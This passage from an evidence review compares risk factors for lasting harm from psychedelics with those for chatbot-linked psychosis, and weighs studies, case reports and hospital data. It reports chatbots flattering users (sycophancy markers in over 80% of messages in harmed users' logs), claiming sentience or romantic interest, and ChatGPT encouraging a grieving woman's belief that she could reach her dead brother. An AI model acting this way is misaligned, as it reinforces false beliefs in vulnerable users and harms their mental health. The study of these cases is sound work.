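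The 87% and the Guardian's figure use different definitions, so the gap between them doesn't show that psychedelics harm the vulnerable while chatbots harm anyone. The 87% includes problems that no doctor had diagnosed, in the participants or their families, and one participant was counted for "pretty standard occasional anxiety". Only four of the 15 (27%) had a diagnosis of their own before the trip, about half the share in the first-hand chatbot reports. Prior diagnosis is the closest thing to a common definition, and it reverses the contrast. But with four people out of 15, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 55%, so the reversal is weak evidence too.

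The study also has no comparison group. The relative risk would be 6.5 if half of all psychedelic users would report a personal or family history under the same broad definition, but 1.6 if 80% would. Many people would find something to report if they considered their parents, siblings and own worst years, so 80% is not far-fetched.

Bremler and colleagues go further and propose that lasting harm comes from the drug's "plasticity" (its power to make the mind easier to reshape) multiplied by a bad context. This is a claim about moderators. They argue that all twelve of their cases involving a classic psychedelic fit this model, but it would fit almost anybody. They sorted possible causes into four broad themes, covering drugs and doses, psychiatric history, expectations and environment, and relationships. If each theme applied to half of all users, independently of the others, 94% of users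 would match at least one. A group of unharmed users who matched the model much less often would support it, but the study had no such group.

### Hindsight and undiagnosed illness

People who have been harmed want to know why, and the explanation they settle on can change what they remember. The 15 interviews took place an average of 6.8 years after the trip, and in one case 25 years after. One woman's pleasant LSD trip turned to horror when she saw her face in a mirror. She later recalled hearing that one should avoid mirrors, and said, "I think maybe I had a negative expectation in my head." She may be right, but someone who had heard the same warning and saw nothing odd in the mirror would have had no reason to remember it.

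A diagnosis has a similar effect. Five of the 15 received a new psychiatric diagnosis after the trip, and all five said that they had had symptoms beforehand. Two of them learned that they had bipolar disorder and now believed that they had been mildly affected for some time. They may have been right, but it is also natural for someone newly diagnosed to reinterpret periods of restlessness in their youth as early signs.

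With chatbots, hindsight can have the opposite effect. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who became psychotic a few months after he started using Grok. While he was ill he suspected that the chatbot was to blame, but afterwards he spent weeks wondering whether the episode had to do with his troubled past. Then he read about the Human Line Project and talked to Brisson, who told him of hundreds of similar cases, and he decided the chatbot was the cause. His doctors now agree. But someone who has had such a conversation will probably answer a questionnaire differently from someone who has not.

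Jim is also hard to classify. He had never been psychotic or manic, but he had diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), had smoked cannabis from the age of 13 and had briefly been addicted to heroin. One researcher could reasonably record "no history of psychosis" and another "history of mental illness", and these would move h in different directions.

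Some people with no recorded history have an illness that nobody has noticed, or one that is just beginning. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks, first for his master's thesis and then for advice on self-development. He became severely manic and believed he had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from American tariffs. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

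This case is good evidence against the idea that only people with a known history are at risk. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the mania, because bipolar disorder often first appears at about that age, and having no history does not rule it out. A full recovery does not show that ChatGPT was the cause, since people also recover from manic episodes unrelated to chatbots.

### Illness can increase use

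Heavy use is the factor most open to reverse causation, meaning that the harm may lead to the heavy use. Someone who is becoming manic and sleeping less may well spend the extra hours typing to a chatbot. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Some patients with psychosis use chatbots a great deal, and nobody yet knows how the two are connected. Losing a job or a partner, for example, could also lead to both.

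Jim's hours of chatbot use seem to include both a possible cause of his psychosis and one of its consequences, so a researcher who added them up would mix the two. He was talking to Grok for hours at a time within days of starting, before his family saw that anything was seriously wrong. Once he was plainly unwell, they encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, and after he was detained, the hospital let him keep his devices.

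Records kept at the time help with this because they show the order of events. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had been harmed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Declarations of romantic interest, and claims by the chatbot to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. The researchers acknowledge that such messages could promote heavy use or result from it. Because everyone in the study had been harmed, the logs also cannot show what sets these users apart. More than 80% of the chatbot's messages showed markers of sycophancy, but it may flatter people who stay well just as often.

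Psychedelic research has a milder version of the problem. The drug cannot influence a dose chosen beforehand, but an illness that has already begun can. Bremler and colleagues interviewed a man who woke at two in the morning after two or three hours' sleep, too excited about a new vial of LSD to go back to bed. He took a drop every hour until seven or eight, and shortly afterwards doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder. The interviewers recorded a very high dose as a possible cause, but sleeplessness, excitement and recklessness are also signs that a manic episode is starting.

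### Which studies could settle it

Five kinds of study bear on whether a factor matters. They appear here from weakest to strongest for this particular purpose.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | That a harm can occur in a person without the factor | The person might have fallen ill anyway |
| Case-only sample | How common the factor is among harmed people who come forward | No unharmed users |
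| Survey of harmed and unharmed users | Whether the factor is more common among the harmed | Hindsight, and uncertainty about what came first |
| Prospective cohort | Whether the factor was there before the harm | People with the factor differ in other ways too |
| Randomised trial | Whether changing the exposure or the surroundings changes the outcome | Usually too small for rare harms |

The quality of the evidence varies a good deal within each row. A psychiatrist's case report, with a physical examination and a follow-up, is far better than a newspaper story. Researchers writing in Stuff (2026) reviewed cases reported in the media and found only one that cited formal clinical or police records. The stories also did not consistently mention earlier illness, drug use or stress, so a reader cannot assume these were absent when a story leaves them out.

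In a prospective cohort, researchers record the factors before the outcome, as Haijen and colleagues did with people who were planning to take a psychedelic. This prevents hindsight from affecting the records, and measuring symptoms at the start as well deals with much of the reverse causation. To test for a moderator, the cohort also needs people who do not take the drug or use the chatbot, because researchers cannot estimate w without them.

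A randomised trial is the best way to rule out other explanations, because it assigns the exposure by chance. Researchers can't randomly assign a psychiatric history, but they could recruit people with and without one and then, for example, randomly give each person a flattering chatbot or a more sceptical one. They can randomise surroundings directly, by seating some volunteers with a companion and others alone in an empty room.

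Breakdowns are so rare that a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000. Even among people with a psychiatric history, where the invented risk rises from 100 to 200 per 100,000, it would need about 23,500 in each group. No psychedelic trial is close to that size, and most exclude people with a history of psychosis. Trials therefore measure more common outcomes, such as fear during a session or how firmly someone holds a belief after a conversation, and they can test quite rigorously whether a factor changes those. Whether the same factor also changes the risk of a breakdown depends on how closely the two outcomes are linked.

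## Mindset, expectations and state before use

Several studies have tested whether set predicts fear during a psychedelic session. Greń and colleagues divide set into lasting traits, the person's state just before taking the drug, and their expectations. A volunteer could be calm by temperament, upset that morning and hopeful about the session, and each of these might affect it differently.

### Psilocybin in the laboratory

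In *Prediction of Psilocybin Response in Healthy Volunteers*, Erich Studerus and colleagues (2012) pooled data from 23 experiments run at their Zurich laboratory between 1992 and 2011, covering 409 sessions in which 261 healthy volunteers took psilocybin. They tested 24 possible predictors, including dose, age, personality and mood just before the session, against 15 measures of the drug's effects, including bliss, visions and anxiety.

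Dose had the largest effect in 12 of the 15 models, but not in the model for anxiety. Having a positron emission tomography (PET) brain scan during the session was the strongest predictor of anxiety, with more than twice the effect of dose. Volunteers who were emotionally excitable beforehand (nervous, fidgety or annoyed, for example) also had more anxiety. They reported more spiritual experience too, so excitability seems to have made sessions more intense in general. Younger volunteers reported more trouble controlling their thoughts, but not clearly more anxiety.

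Volunteers who felt anxious or depressed beforehand did not have significantly more unpleasant sessions, which is surprising if psilocybin amplifies a person's existing mood. The way mood was measured may explain this. The scale for anxious and depressed mood had only four items, compared with eleven for excitability, and volunteers' scores on it varied little. The two scales also had a correlation of 0.5, so the statistical procedure often kept only one of them.

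Absorption, the readiness to become immersed in imagery, ideas or experiences, was the second most important predictor overall. It was more strongly associated with mystical and visual effects than with fear. Only 73 of the 261 volunteers had filled in the absorption questionnaire, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from other answers. This method is standard but leaves a wider margin of error.

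Even with all these predictors, more than 80% of the variation in anxiety remained unexplained. The choice of predictors was also unstable. When the researchers repeated their selection procedure on thousands of resampled versions of the data, the most common combination for anxiety came up only 0.3% of the time. The people most likely to react badly were also missing, because the laboratory turned away anyone with a personal or family history of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression, and most of the experiments excluded people who were highly unstable emotionally.

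The same data allow a rare test of the claim that psychedelics are amplifiers. If they are, a higher dose should widen the gap between the responses of excitable and calm volunteers. Studerus and colleagues tested whether dose interacted with any of the 23 other predictors for any of the 15 effects, a total of 345 combinations. Twelve interactions were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 17 expected by chance.

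This counts against strong amplification, at least between a moderate and a high dose, but doesn't rule it out, because interactions are hard to detect in a sample this size. The researchers had also transformed all their outcome scales before the analysis, which can make an interaction disappear, just as switching from added cases to ratios can. Comparing the drug with a placebo would not have helped much, because most volunteers who realised they had taken a placebo rated everything close to zero.

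### Before and after a planned trip

Haijen, Kaelen and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Responses to Psychedelics*, followed people who already planned to take a psychedelic. Participants filled in online surveys a week and a day before the trip, then a day, two weeks and four weeks after it. Of the 654 people who started, 379 reported on the trip and 212 completed the last survey. The model of challenging experiences is based on roughly 200 people with complete answers.

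| Predictor | Standardised coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Set | −0.32 | below 0.001 |
| Recreational intention | −0.22 | 0.006 |
| Dose | +0.22 | 0.005 |
| Absorption | +0.22 | 0.01 |
| Setting | −0.14 | 0.07 |
| Clear intentions | −0.13 | 0.09 |

Standardised coefficients put all the predictors on the same scale. If two people differ by one standard deviation on set and match on the other predictors, the model predicts that the one with the better set will score 0.32 standard deviations lower on the Challenging Experience Questionnaire. The whole model explained 32% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.32), so most of the variation came from things the surveys did not capture.

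"Set" here mostly means readiness for the trip, which is narrower than what Leary meant by it. The researchers wrote twelve statements and reduced them to three scores using principal component analysis, which combines answers that tend to go together. People scored high on set if they felt comfortable about the trip, open to it, well prepared, in a good mood and ready to surrender to whatever happened. They scored lower if they felt anxious or, to a lesser extent, preoccupied with work.

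The statement "I have strong expectations for the upcoming experience" fell into a different component, along with having a clear intention. Scoring high on this component did not clearly protect people from a hard trip, but it was associated with more mystical experience (+0.18) and stronger visual effects (+0.16). People who scored high also tended to be slightly more anxious. The statement doesn't specify what the person expects, so someone convinced that the trip would heal them and someone convinced that it would be a nightmare could give the same answer. We therefore can't tell from this study whether expecting a bad trip helps to cause one.

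Recreational intention combined the motives of fun, company and, more weakly, curiosity. It may appear protective only because people who want a pleasant evening avoid painful subjects. Participants who planned to confront difficult emotions had somewhat harder trips (a correlation of 0.22), but the broader "emotional" group of motives made almost no difference after controlling for the other variables in the model.

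Participants rated their set before the trip but reported their dose afterwards, so a difficult trip may have led some of them to assume they had taken a large dose. Even the ratings of set don't prove that feeling unready causes difficult trips. Someone going through a divorce may feel unready because of it, and the divorce could make the trip difficult however well they prepare.

Set also did not predict who felt worse later. Two weeks after the trip, well-being had fallen in 85 participants and had risen or stayed the same in 194. The two groups did not differ significantly in set, absorption, dose or how challenging the trip had been. They differed only in their well-being at the start, which was higher in the group that declined, probably because those participants had more room to decline.

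### A check with LSD

*Pharmacological and non-pharmacological predictors of the LSD experience in healthy participants* (Vizeli, Studerus and colleagues, 2024) pooled nine trials from Basel, with 213 volunteers and 297 LSD sessions. The study tested 19 predictors against 29 outcomes and corrected for the 551 comparisons, which would otherwise yield many false positives.

Dose was again the strongest predictor of most effects. Volunteers who felt anxious beforehand had more anxiety on the drug. This matched the online survey but not the Zurich results. General well-being before the session was the second strongest predictor overall and was associated with more intense effects of most kinds. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan did not increase anxiety, unlike the PET scans in Zurich.

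| What the person brings | Studerus and colleagues | Haijen and colleagues | Vizeli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervousness just before | More anxiety, if it took the form of excitability | Harder trip, as part of low set | More anxiety |
| Neurotic personality | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| High absorption | No clear effect on anxiety | Harder trip | Not measured |
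| Earlier psychedelic use | No clear effect on anxiety | No clear effect | Less anxiety and loss of control |
| Strong expectations | Not measured | No clear effect | Not measured |

A person's state shortly before taking the drug has the most consistent support as a predictor of bad trips. Neuroticism, a lasting tendency to worry and become upset, has surprisingly little support, although Greń and colleagues list it among the factors most often associated with adverse reactions. An earlier study found the link in the Johns Hopkins survey of bad mushroom trips, but Haijen and colleagues point out that the trip itself may have raised those participants' neuroticism scores.

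The LSD analysis also found that volunteers with a less active form of an enzyme that breaks down LSD had more of the drug in their blood, and more anxiety and loss of control. This enzyme difference has nothing to do with mindset, so if two people take the same amount and feel equally calm, one can still end up with more of the drug in their blood.

### Trips on a placebo

Placebo experiments come closer to isolating expectation. In *Tripping on nothing*, Olson, Suissa-Rocheleau and colleagues (2020) gave 33 students an inert pill and told them it was iprocin, a drug resembling psilocybin. The students spent four hours in a room with coloured lights, a DJ and psychedelic paintings. Actors posing as participants pretended to feel the drug. When reading out each student's heart rate and blood pressure, a researcher subtracted ten units before the pill and added ten afterwards, so that the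 drug would seem to be working.

Twenty of the 33 students (61%) reported some effect. One saw a painting move and change shape, and another felt sick throughout. A third student had a "come-down", felt another "wave" and later asked where she could get the drug. On some scales, a few students scored higher than people typically do on a moderate or high dose of psilocybin. But most felt little, and the average score on a 100-point scale of altered consciousness rose only from 1.3 to 3.8.

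Every student got the same treatment, so the study cannot separate the effect of their expectations from the effects of the music, the actors and the false readings. The trick also did not convince everyone. Just before the researchers revealed it, 12% of the 17 students in the second group were certain that they had taken a psychedelic and 35% were certain that they had taken a placebo.

Strong reactions to placebos also occur in plainer surroundings. Olson and colleagues describe a 1955 experiment in which researchers gave people tap water as if it were LSD. About 13% became anxious, and one person reported symptoms for up to ten hours and needed considerable care. *The phenomenology of psilocybin’s experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects* reports that four volunteers responded strongly to a placebo. Some reactions ended within an hour and a half, but others lasted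 the whole session.

A trip imagined on a placebo may be weaker than one caused by a drug. In *Mixed-methods analysis on psychedelic-augmented meditation experiences from a randomized controlled mindfulness retreat*, people who took a placebo described mostly bodily sensations, and their accounts were less varied than those of people who took DMT, a fast-acting psychedelic, with harmine. Expectations also don't always predict benefits. *Low‐dose psilocybin in short‐lasting unilateral neuralgiform headache attacks* cites a trial with 55 depressed patients in which expectations of a drug were associated with the response to it for escitalopram, a common antidepressant, but not for psilocybin.

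Expectation can produce some drug-like effects in some people, but none of these studies shows that it determines who has a bad trip on a real dose. Studerus and Olson both recommend a balanced placebo design, in which researchers separately vary what people take and what they think they are taking. One of the four resulting groups takes the drug while believing it is a placebo.

The design would suit chatbots well. Researchers could tell half the users that the chatbot may be conscious and has unusual insight, and tell the rest that it generates likely text and often makes mistakes. Within each half, some users would get an agreeable chatbot and others a sceptical one. After an hour of conversation, researchers could measure how firmly users hold a doubtful belief. If what users were told made a difference only with the agreeable chatbot, expectation would be a moderator.

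### Beliefs about chatbots

Starting out with the belief that a chatbot knows more than any human may be riskier than believing it is conscious. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, cite experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of chatbots' answers and trusted a chatbot more if they considered it intelligent. Seeing it as humanlike did not predict trust. Other research they cite found that people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it and more likely to find it magical. The four psychiatrists propose that "deification", or treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god, is a possible risk factor for psychosis.

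That is plausible, but trusting a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is very different from having a delusion. A belief also belongs to set only if the person held it before the conversations began. *LLM-Induced Psychosis*, a forum post by keltan (2025), quotes someone whose partner believed he had used ChatGPT to build an AI "that gives him the answers to the universe" and that he had become a superior human. He may always have been drawn to grand theories, or weeks of chatting may have made him so. If the chatting did, his belief in an all-knowing AI was part of the harm.

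An attraction to mysticism could make such beliefs harder to give up. A commentary in Ecstatic Integration describes how a person absorbed in a chatbot's mystical message might start to notice it in dreams, bodily feelings and coincidences, and then take these as proof that the message is true. The commentary does not test this interpretation.

Absorption might also matter here, since someone who loses themselves in films or music could presumably lose themselves in a long conversation with a chatbot. The psychedelic evidence gives only mild grounds for concern, because it suggests that the trait can make experiences more vivid or longer-lasting without making people ill. In the online survey, absorption was more strongly associated with mystical experiences (+0.35) than with challenging ones. *Prediction of hallucinogen persisting perception disorder and thought disturbance symptoms* reports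 that it also predicted visual disturbances that were still present four weeks after a trip. More than 30% of the sample had such disturbances, but fewer than 1% found them distressing.

Researchers would have to measure absorption or magical thinking in chatbot users before heavy use begins, because a month of discussing a hidden cosmic truth would probably raise anyone's score for unusual beliefs.

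### A woman looking for her brother

Pierre and colleagues describe the woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her case contains nearly every element of set that writers on chatbots have proposed. Ms. A, as they call her, was a medical professional with diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety and ADHD. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and understood them well, but had never used a chatbot.

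After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. She asked some mundane questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more and told it to use "magical realism energy".

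ChatGPT wrote that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed online traces of his life and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it wrote that she was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and believing that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, gradually reduced the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

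Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier medicines. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. She also had long conversations with it about their developing relationship. ChatGPT now ran on GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep because of air travel and the delusions returned. She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital and recovered on the same antipsychotic as before.

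| | First episode | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36 hours without sleep, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Yes | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | None | Stopped after she left hospital |
| Chatbot use | Intense, over a short period | Extensive |
| Encouragement from the chatbot | Clear in the chat logs | Largely absent |

The relapse is unusually informative because she became psychotic again without the chatbot's encouragement, which was the main thing missing the second time. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports a more coincidental role for ChatGPT. Sarma, one of the four psychiatrists, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and suggests in UCSF's account that heavy chatbot use could likewise be a symptom.

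Lack of sleep came before both episodes. A hospital rota and a flight had kept her awake, so the sleep loss was probably not just a sign that mania was starting. She had also been using ChatGPT again, with no reported return of the delusions until the flight. This is better evidence for sleep loss as a trigger than most chatbot cases provide. However, the stimulant and the lack of an antipsychotic probably made her more vulnerable, and someone who has been psychotic once can relapse more easily.

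The chat logs from the first episode are still evidence that ChatGPT contributed. The psychiatrists judged that the chatbot helped to form the delusion, unlike a television that a patient merely believes is sending messages. The most reasonable reading is that exhaustion and a stimulant put the woman at risk of psychosis, and that grief and ChatGPT together supplied much of what she came to believe. Nobody can tell from one patient whether she would also have become psychotic after a night spent looking through her brother's old emails instead.

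Her case also shows that understanding the technology is not enough to protect someone. She knew how language models work, but she described herself as having long been prone to magical thinking.

### Drugs and interest in mysticism

In *The rise of parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners said they had "awakened" a chatbot or met a being inside it, and recorded 115 cases. The strongest predictors appeared to be psychedelic or heavy cannabis use, mental illness or neurological differences, and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. Sexual and romantic role play did not seem to matter. The users ranged from grandmothers and teenage boys to homeless addicts and successful software developers.

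These are informal impressions with no comparison group. The link with mysticism is partly circular, because Lopez was looking for chatbot personas that talk about spirals, consciousness and enlightenment, and people with no interest in these subjects would be less likely to keep such a persona going and post its writings. Forums about conscious AI may also attract psychedelic users whether or not chatbots harm them. Lopez considered most of the relationships harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs, but found that psychosis was uncommon.

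If Lopez is right about psychedelics, the finding fits poorly with the drug research. The LSD volunteers with more experience of hallucinogens had less anxiety and loss of control, perhaps because they knew what to expect. But familiarity with LSD may not prepare someone for a chatbot, and a history of drug use may instead be more common among people who seek unusual states of mind.

Taking a drug while using a chatbot is a separate issue, because the drug can cause psychosis or mania by itself. Press reports often omit drug use, which Pierre and colleagues suspect could include cannabis, prescription stimulants or even caffeine. Drugs cannot explain every case, though. The forum user who compared "ChatGPT psychosis" to being high reported taking only aspirin, vitamins, electrolytes and the occasional drink.

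### People who only wanted help with a task

Someone who takes LSD knows it will alter their mind. They can wait for a good week, decide what they want from the trip and prepare for it. The statements that Haijen and colleagues used, such as feeling "ready to surrender to whatever will be", would make little sense to someone opening ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet.

Many of the known cases began with an everyday task, including that of the man who went from his son's school assignment to a supposedly groundbreaking formula. An ordinary purpose could still be less risky than a spiritual one. Suppose 95% of all users start with everyday tasks, and 80% of harmed users did. The relative risk would then be (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.95/0.05), or about 0.2, so people who started with everyday tasks would have about a fifth of the risk of everyone else, even though they made up four out of five cases.

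The same caution applies to people who use a chatbot for therapy, as Ms. A did before her relapse. Pierre and colleagues cite a survey of chatbot users who said they had a mental health condition, in which nearly half had used chatbots for psychological support. Therapeutic use will therefore be present in many cases of harm even if it adds no risk.

Some chatbot users do set out to have an unusual experience. In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often begun with a "seed", text that other people had posted online for awakening a chatbot. Like the students at the placebo party, these users had learned from other people what was supposed to happen. But a seed also changes what the chatbot writes. Lopez tried a few, and about half produced the kind of persona they were meant to.

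The person's state just before use is probably the part of set that carries over best from psychedelics to chatbots. Exhaustion, agitation and grief can affect anybody, whatever their intentions. But the drug studies link that state to fear during a session. The evidence that sleep loss can cause delusions comes instead from psychiatry and from patients like Ms. A. None of the three prediction studies tested sleep.

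Preparation and intention apply less well to chatbots, since most people never prepare to use one and their purpose can change along the way. A psychedelic user's set is in place before the drug takes effect, whereas a chatbot user brings a new one to every conversation, and the previous conversation may have helped to form it. The man with the formula started using ChatGPT for homework, but by the third week he was opening it believing he was a mathematical genius. A researcher who recorded his intentions only on the first day would have missed that change.

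## History of mental illness, family history and age

A diagnosis or a parent's schizophrenia remains part of a chatbot user's history even as the user's mood and purpose change from one conversation to the next. Psychedelic researchers treat this history as the most serious risk factor. *Psychedelic-induced hypomania and mania* (Eskinazi, Nasserdine and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern trials generally exclude people who have been psychotic or manic, people with bipolar disorder (episodes of mania, usually alternating with depression) and people with a parent, sibling or child who has bipolar disorder.

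### Why trials turn people away

Researchers fear that a psychedelic could trigger a psychosis that outlasts the drug's effects, or worsen an existing one. Psychedelics might also trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, because they work mainly by stimulating a serotonin receptor, and antidepressants that act on serotonin can have this effect. Family history matters because schizophrenia and bipolar disorder run in families and often appear only in early adulthood, so a healthy 20-year-old whose mother has schizophrenia may be at risk without yet showing any symptoms.

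The policy protects volunteers, but it prevents trials from measuring the danger it guards against. If no volunteer has a history, F is zero for everyone in the risk model, and researchers cannot estimate v (what a history adds on its own) or w (what it adds to the effect of the drug). A trial with no breakdowns shows that the drug is fairly safe for people with no known vulnerability. Some early trials now admit people with bipolar II disorder, which has milder highs, but the evidence on everyone else with a history comes from very old trials, surveys and hospital records.

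### LSD for patients with schizophrenia

Before the exclusions, psychiatrists gave LSD to patients with schizophrenia quite freely. *Reconsidering evidence for psychedelic-induced psychosis* (Sabé, Sulstarova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 131 publications going back to 1947. In the 1947 study, six patients with treatment-resistant schizophrenia took 130 micrograms each, a full dose by modern standards, and none got worse. In 1949 another psychiatrist gave up to 280 micrograms to 30 patients, and none of them got worse either.

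In the uncontrolled trials that included people with schizophrenia, 3.8% developed long-lasting psychotic symptoms, which the review defines as lasting more than 48 hours. That is about 19 times the 0.2% rate of psychosis after a psychedelic in uncontrolled trials generally. The illness itself could account for the whole difference, because psychotic symptoms come and go in schizophrenia without any LSD, and these trials had no untreated patients for comparison. Psychiatrists of the time also used the diagnosis loosely, so some of the patients may not have had schizophrenia as doctors now define it.

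The review also reports that psychosis followed psychedelic use in 0.6% of people in randomised trials but only 0.002% in population studies. The trials screened people more carefully, which should have lowered their rate, so the 300-fold difference probably has more to do with monitoring than with the drug. Sabé and colleagues conclude that schizophrenia "might not be a definite exclusion criterion" for future trials, but recommend caution until there is better evidence. Their recommendation of caution has more support than their conclusion about schizophrenia.

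### Relatives with psychosis or bipolar disorder

The most direct test of history as a moderator is a survey of 2,822 American adults, *Psychedelic use and psychiatric risks* (Simonsson, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023). Of these adults, 613 had used a psychedelic at some point. The survey asked six yes-or-no questions about psychotic symptoms in the past two weeks, such as believing that one had special powers. Users and non-users answered "yes" to almost the same number of questions, 0.30 and 0.33 on average.

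The picture changed when the researchers took family history into account. They counted anyone with a first- or second-degree relative (which includes grandparents, aunts and uncles) who had a psychotic or bipolar disorder, and adjusted for age, income, other drugs and several other variables. The coefficients of their model give these differences from non-users with no such relative:

| | Non-users | Psychedelic users |
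|---|---|---|
| No family history | 0 | −0.10 |
| Family history | +0.05 | +0.16 |

The interaction, w, was 0.21 (p = 0.010). Among people with a family history, users had 0.11 more symptoms than non-users, or roughly one extra "yes" answer for every nine people. That is far from a breakdown, though a small average difference can result from large differences in a few people.

For a personal history of psychosis, the interaction was −0.02. This seems backwards, since a user's own psychosis ought to matter more than a relative's. But only 72 users had a personal history, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.28 to 0.24) includes 0.21, the estimate for family history, so the survey does not show that the two kinds of history differ.

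Personal history is also harder to interpret than family history. Simonsson and colleagues did not ask whether the illness or the drug use came first. If LSD triggered someone's first psychosis in 1995, the survey counts it as personal history, and successful treatment since then would lower their score. Family history avoids this problem because a person's drug use does not cause schizophrenia in their relatives.

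A Swedish study of 16,255 adolescent twins, which Eskinazi and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. Psychedelic use was associated with more manic symptoms among those with a greater genetic liability to schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder, the form with full mania. Two studies using different measures of inherited risk have therefore found an interaction between that risk and psychedelic use. However, both collected data at only one point in time, and Eskinazi and colleagues rate both as having a serious risk of bias.

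The evidence on people with bipolar disorder is mixed. Eskinazi and colleagues report mood disturbances in 5.8% of people in controlled trials of psilocybin for depression and in up to 30% of people with bipolar disorder who took psychedelics on their own. These disturbances range from euphoria or low mood to full mania, so neither figure shows how often mania occurred. In one survey of 541 people with bipolar disorder, 32% reported new or stronger symptoms after psilocybin, but the question combined mania with anxiety and poor sleep. Only 3.3% had used emergency services.

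Another study in the review followed 807 people from before a psychedelic experience until four weeks afterwards. Mental health had clearly deteriorated in 16.4% of them. The share was 12.5% among those with bipolar disorder and 31.2% among those with a personality disorder. If people with personality disorders are at higher risk, screening only for psychosis and bipolar disorder would miss them.

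### What hospital records add

In *Hospital-based care for hallucinogens and risk of mania and bipolar disorder*, Myran, MacDonald-Spracklin and colleagues (2025) studied a much more serious outcome, mania, using the records of Ontario's public health system. They began with 9.3 million people aged 14 to 65 who had no recent diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 7,285 had gone to an emergency department or been in hospital because of a hallucinogen, a category that includes ketamine and PCP as well as psychedelics. Within three years, 1.43% of them needed emergency or hospital care for mania, compared with 0.06% of people of the same age and sex in the general population.

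The hallucinogen patients had about 25 times the risk of the general population, but the two groups had little in common beyond age and sex. In the previous five years, 49% of the hallucinogen patients had received emergency or hospital care for their mental health, compared with 4.8% of the general population. The figures were 12.6% and 0.5% for schizophrenia, and 11.6% and 0.3% for homelessness. Myran and colleagues therefore weighted the data toward people whose records made them about equally likely to be in either group. After this weighting, the hallucinogen patients' risk was six times as high (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 10.8).

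They also tried comparing the hallucinogen patients with other patients.

| Comparison group | Mania within three years | Relative risk after hallucinogen care, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.06% | 6.0 |
| Patients treated for any other reason | 0.39% | 2.4 |
| Patients treated because of cannabis | 1.66% | 0.9 |

The hallucinogen seems to matter less the more the comparison group resembles people who need hospital care after taking drugs. Perhaps cannabis and hallucinogens raise the risk of mania equally. Or perhaps many people who need emergency care after taking either drug were already becoming ill, which led them to take more of it or take it more recklessly. The records also lack information on family history and childhood trauma, which could account for part of the sixfold risk. These figures don't apply to the typical user, who never needs hospital care.

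Myran and colleagues did not test whether a history of mental illness was a moderator, but their tables allow a rough test. They repeated the analysis without people who had recently had emergency or hospital care for a mood disorder, mainly depression. Subtracting those results from the full results gives the figures for the excluded group.

| Earlier emergency or hospital care for a mood disorder | General population | After hallucinogen care | Added cases per 100 people | Ratio |
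|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.05% | 1.07% | 1.0 | 22 |
| Yes | 0.61% | 3.08% | 2.5 | 5 |

Among people with an earlier mood disorder, hallucinogen care is associated with more added cases of mania, but a much smaller ratio, than among people without one. Whether an earlier mood disorder strengthens the link therefore depends on the scale used, as with the invented figures for chatbot users. The mania figures are unadjusted, and the 0.61% is based on seven people, so the exact ratio of 5 is unreliable.

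A smaller study, *Clinical Characteristics of Emergency Visits Related to Recreational Psychedelic Use* (Bhatt, Friedman and colleagues, 2026), included only patients who had reached an emergency department. Of the 232 visits it examined in San Diego, 11.2% ended in a psychiatric admission. The odds of admission were about 13 times as high for patients with a history of bipolar disorder and 17 times as high for those with a psychotic disorder. Depression and anxiety made no significant difference.

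The confidence intervals are very wide, from 2.4 to 70 for bipolar disorder and from 2 to 187 for psychotic disorders, because the model had more than a dozen predictors and was based on about 26 admissions. Admission also depends on a doctor's judgment, and a doctor may well admit a patient with a bipolar diagnosis but send home an equally agitated patient with no history.

### Chatbot users with a psychiatric history

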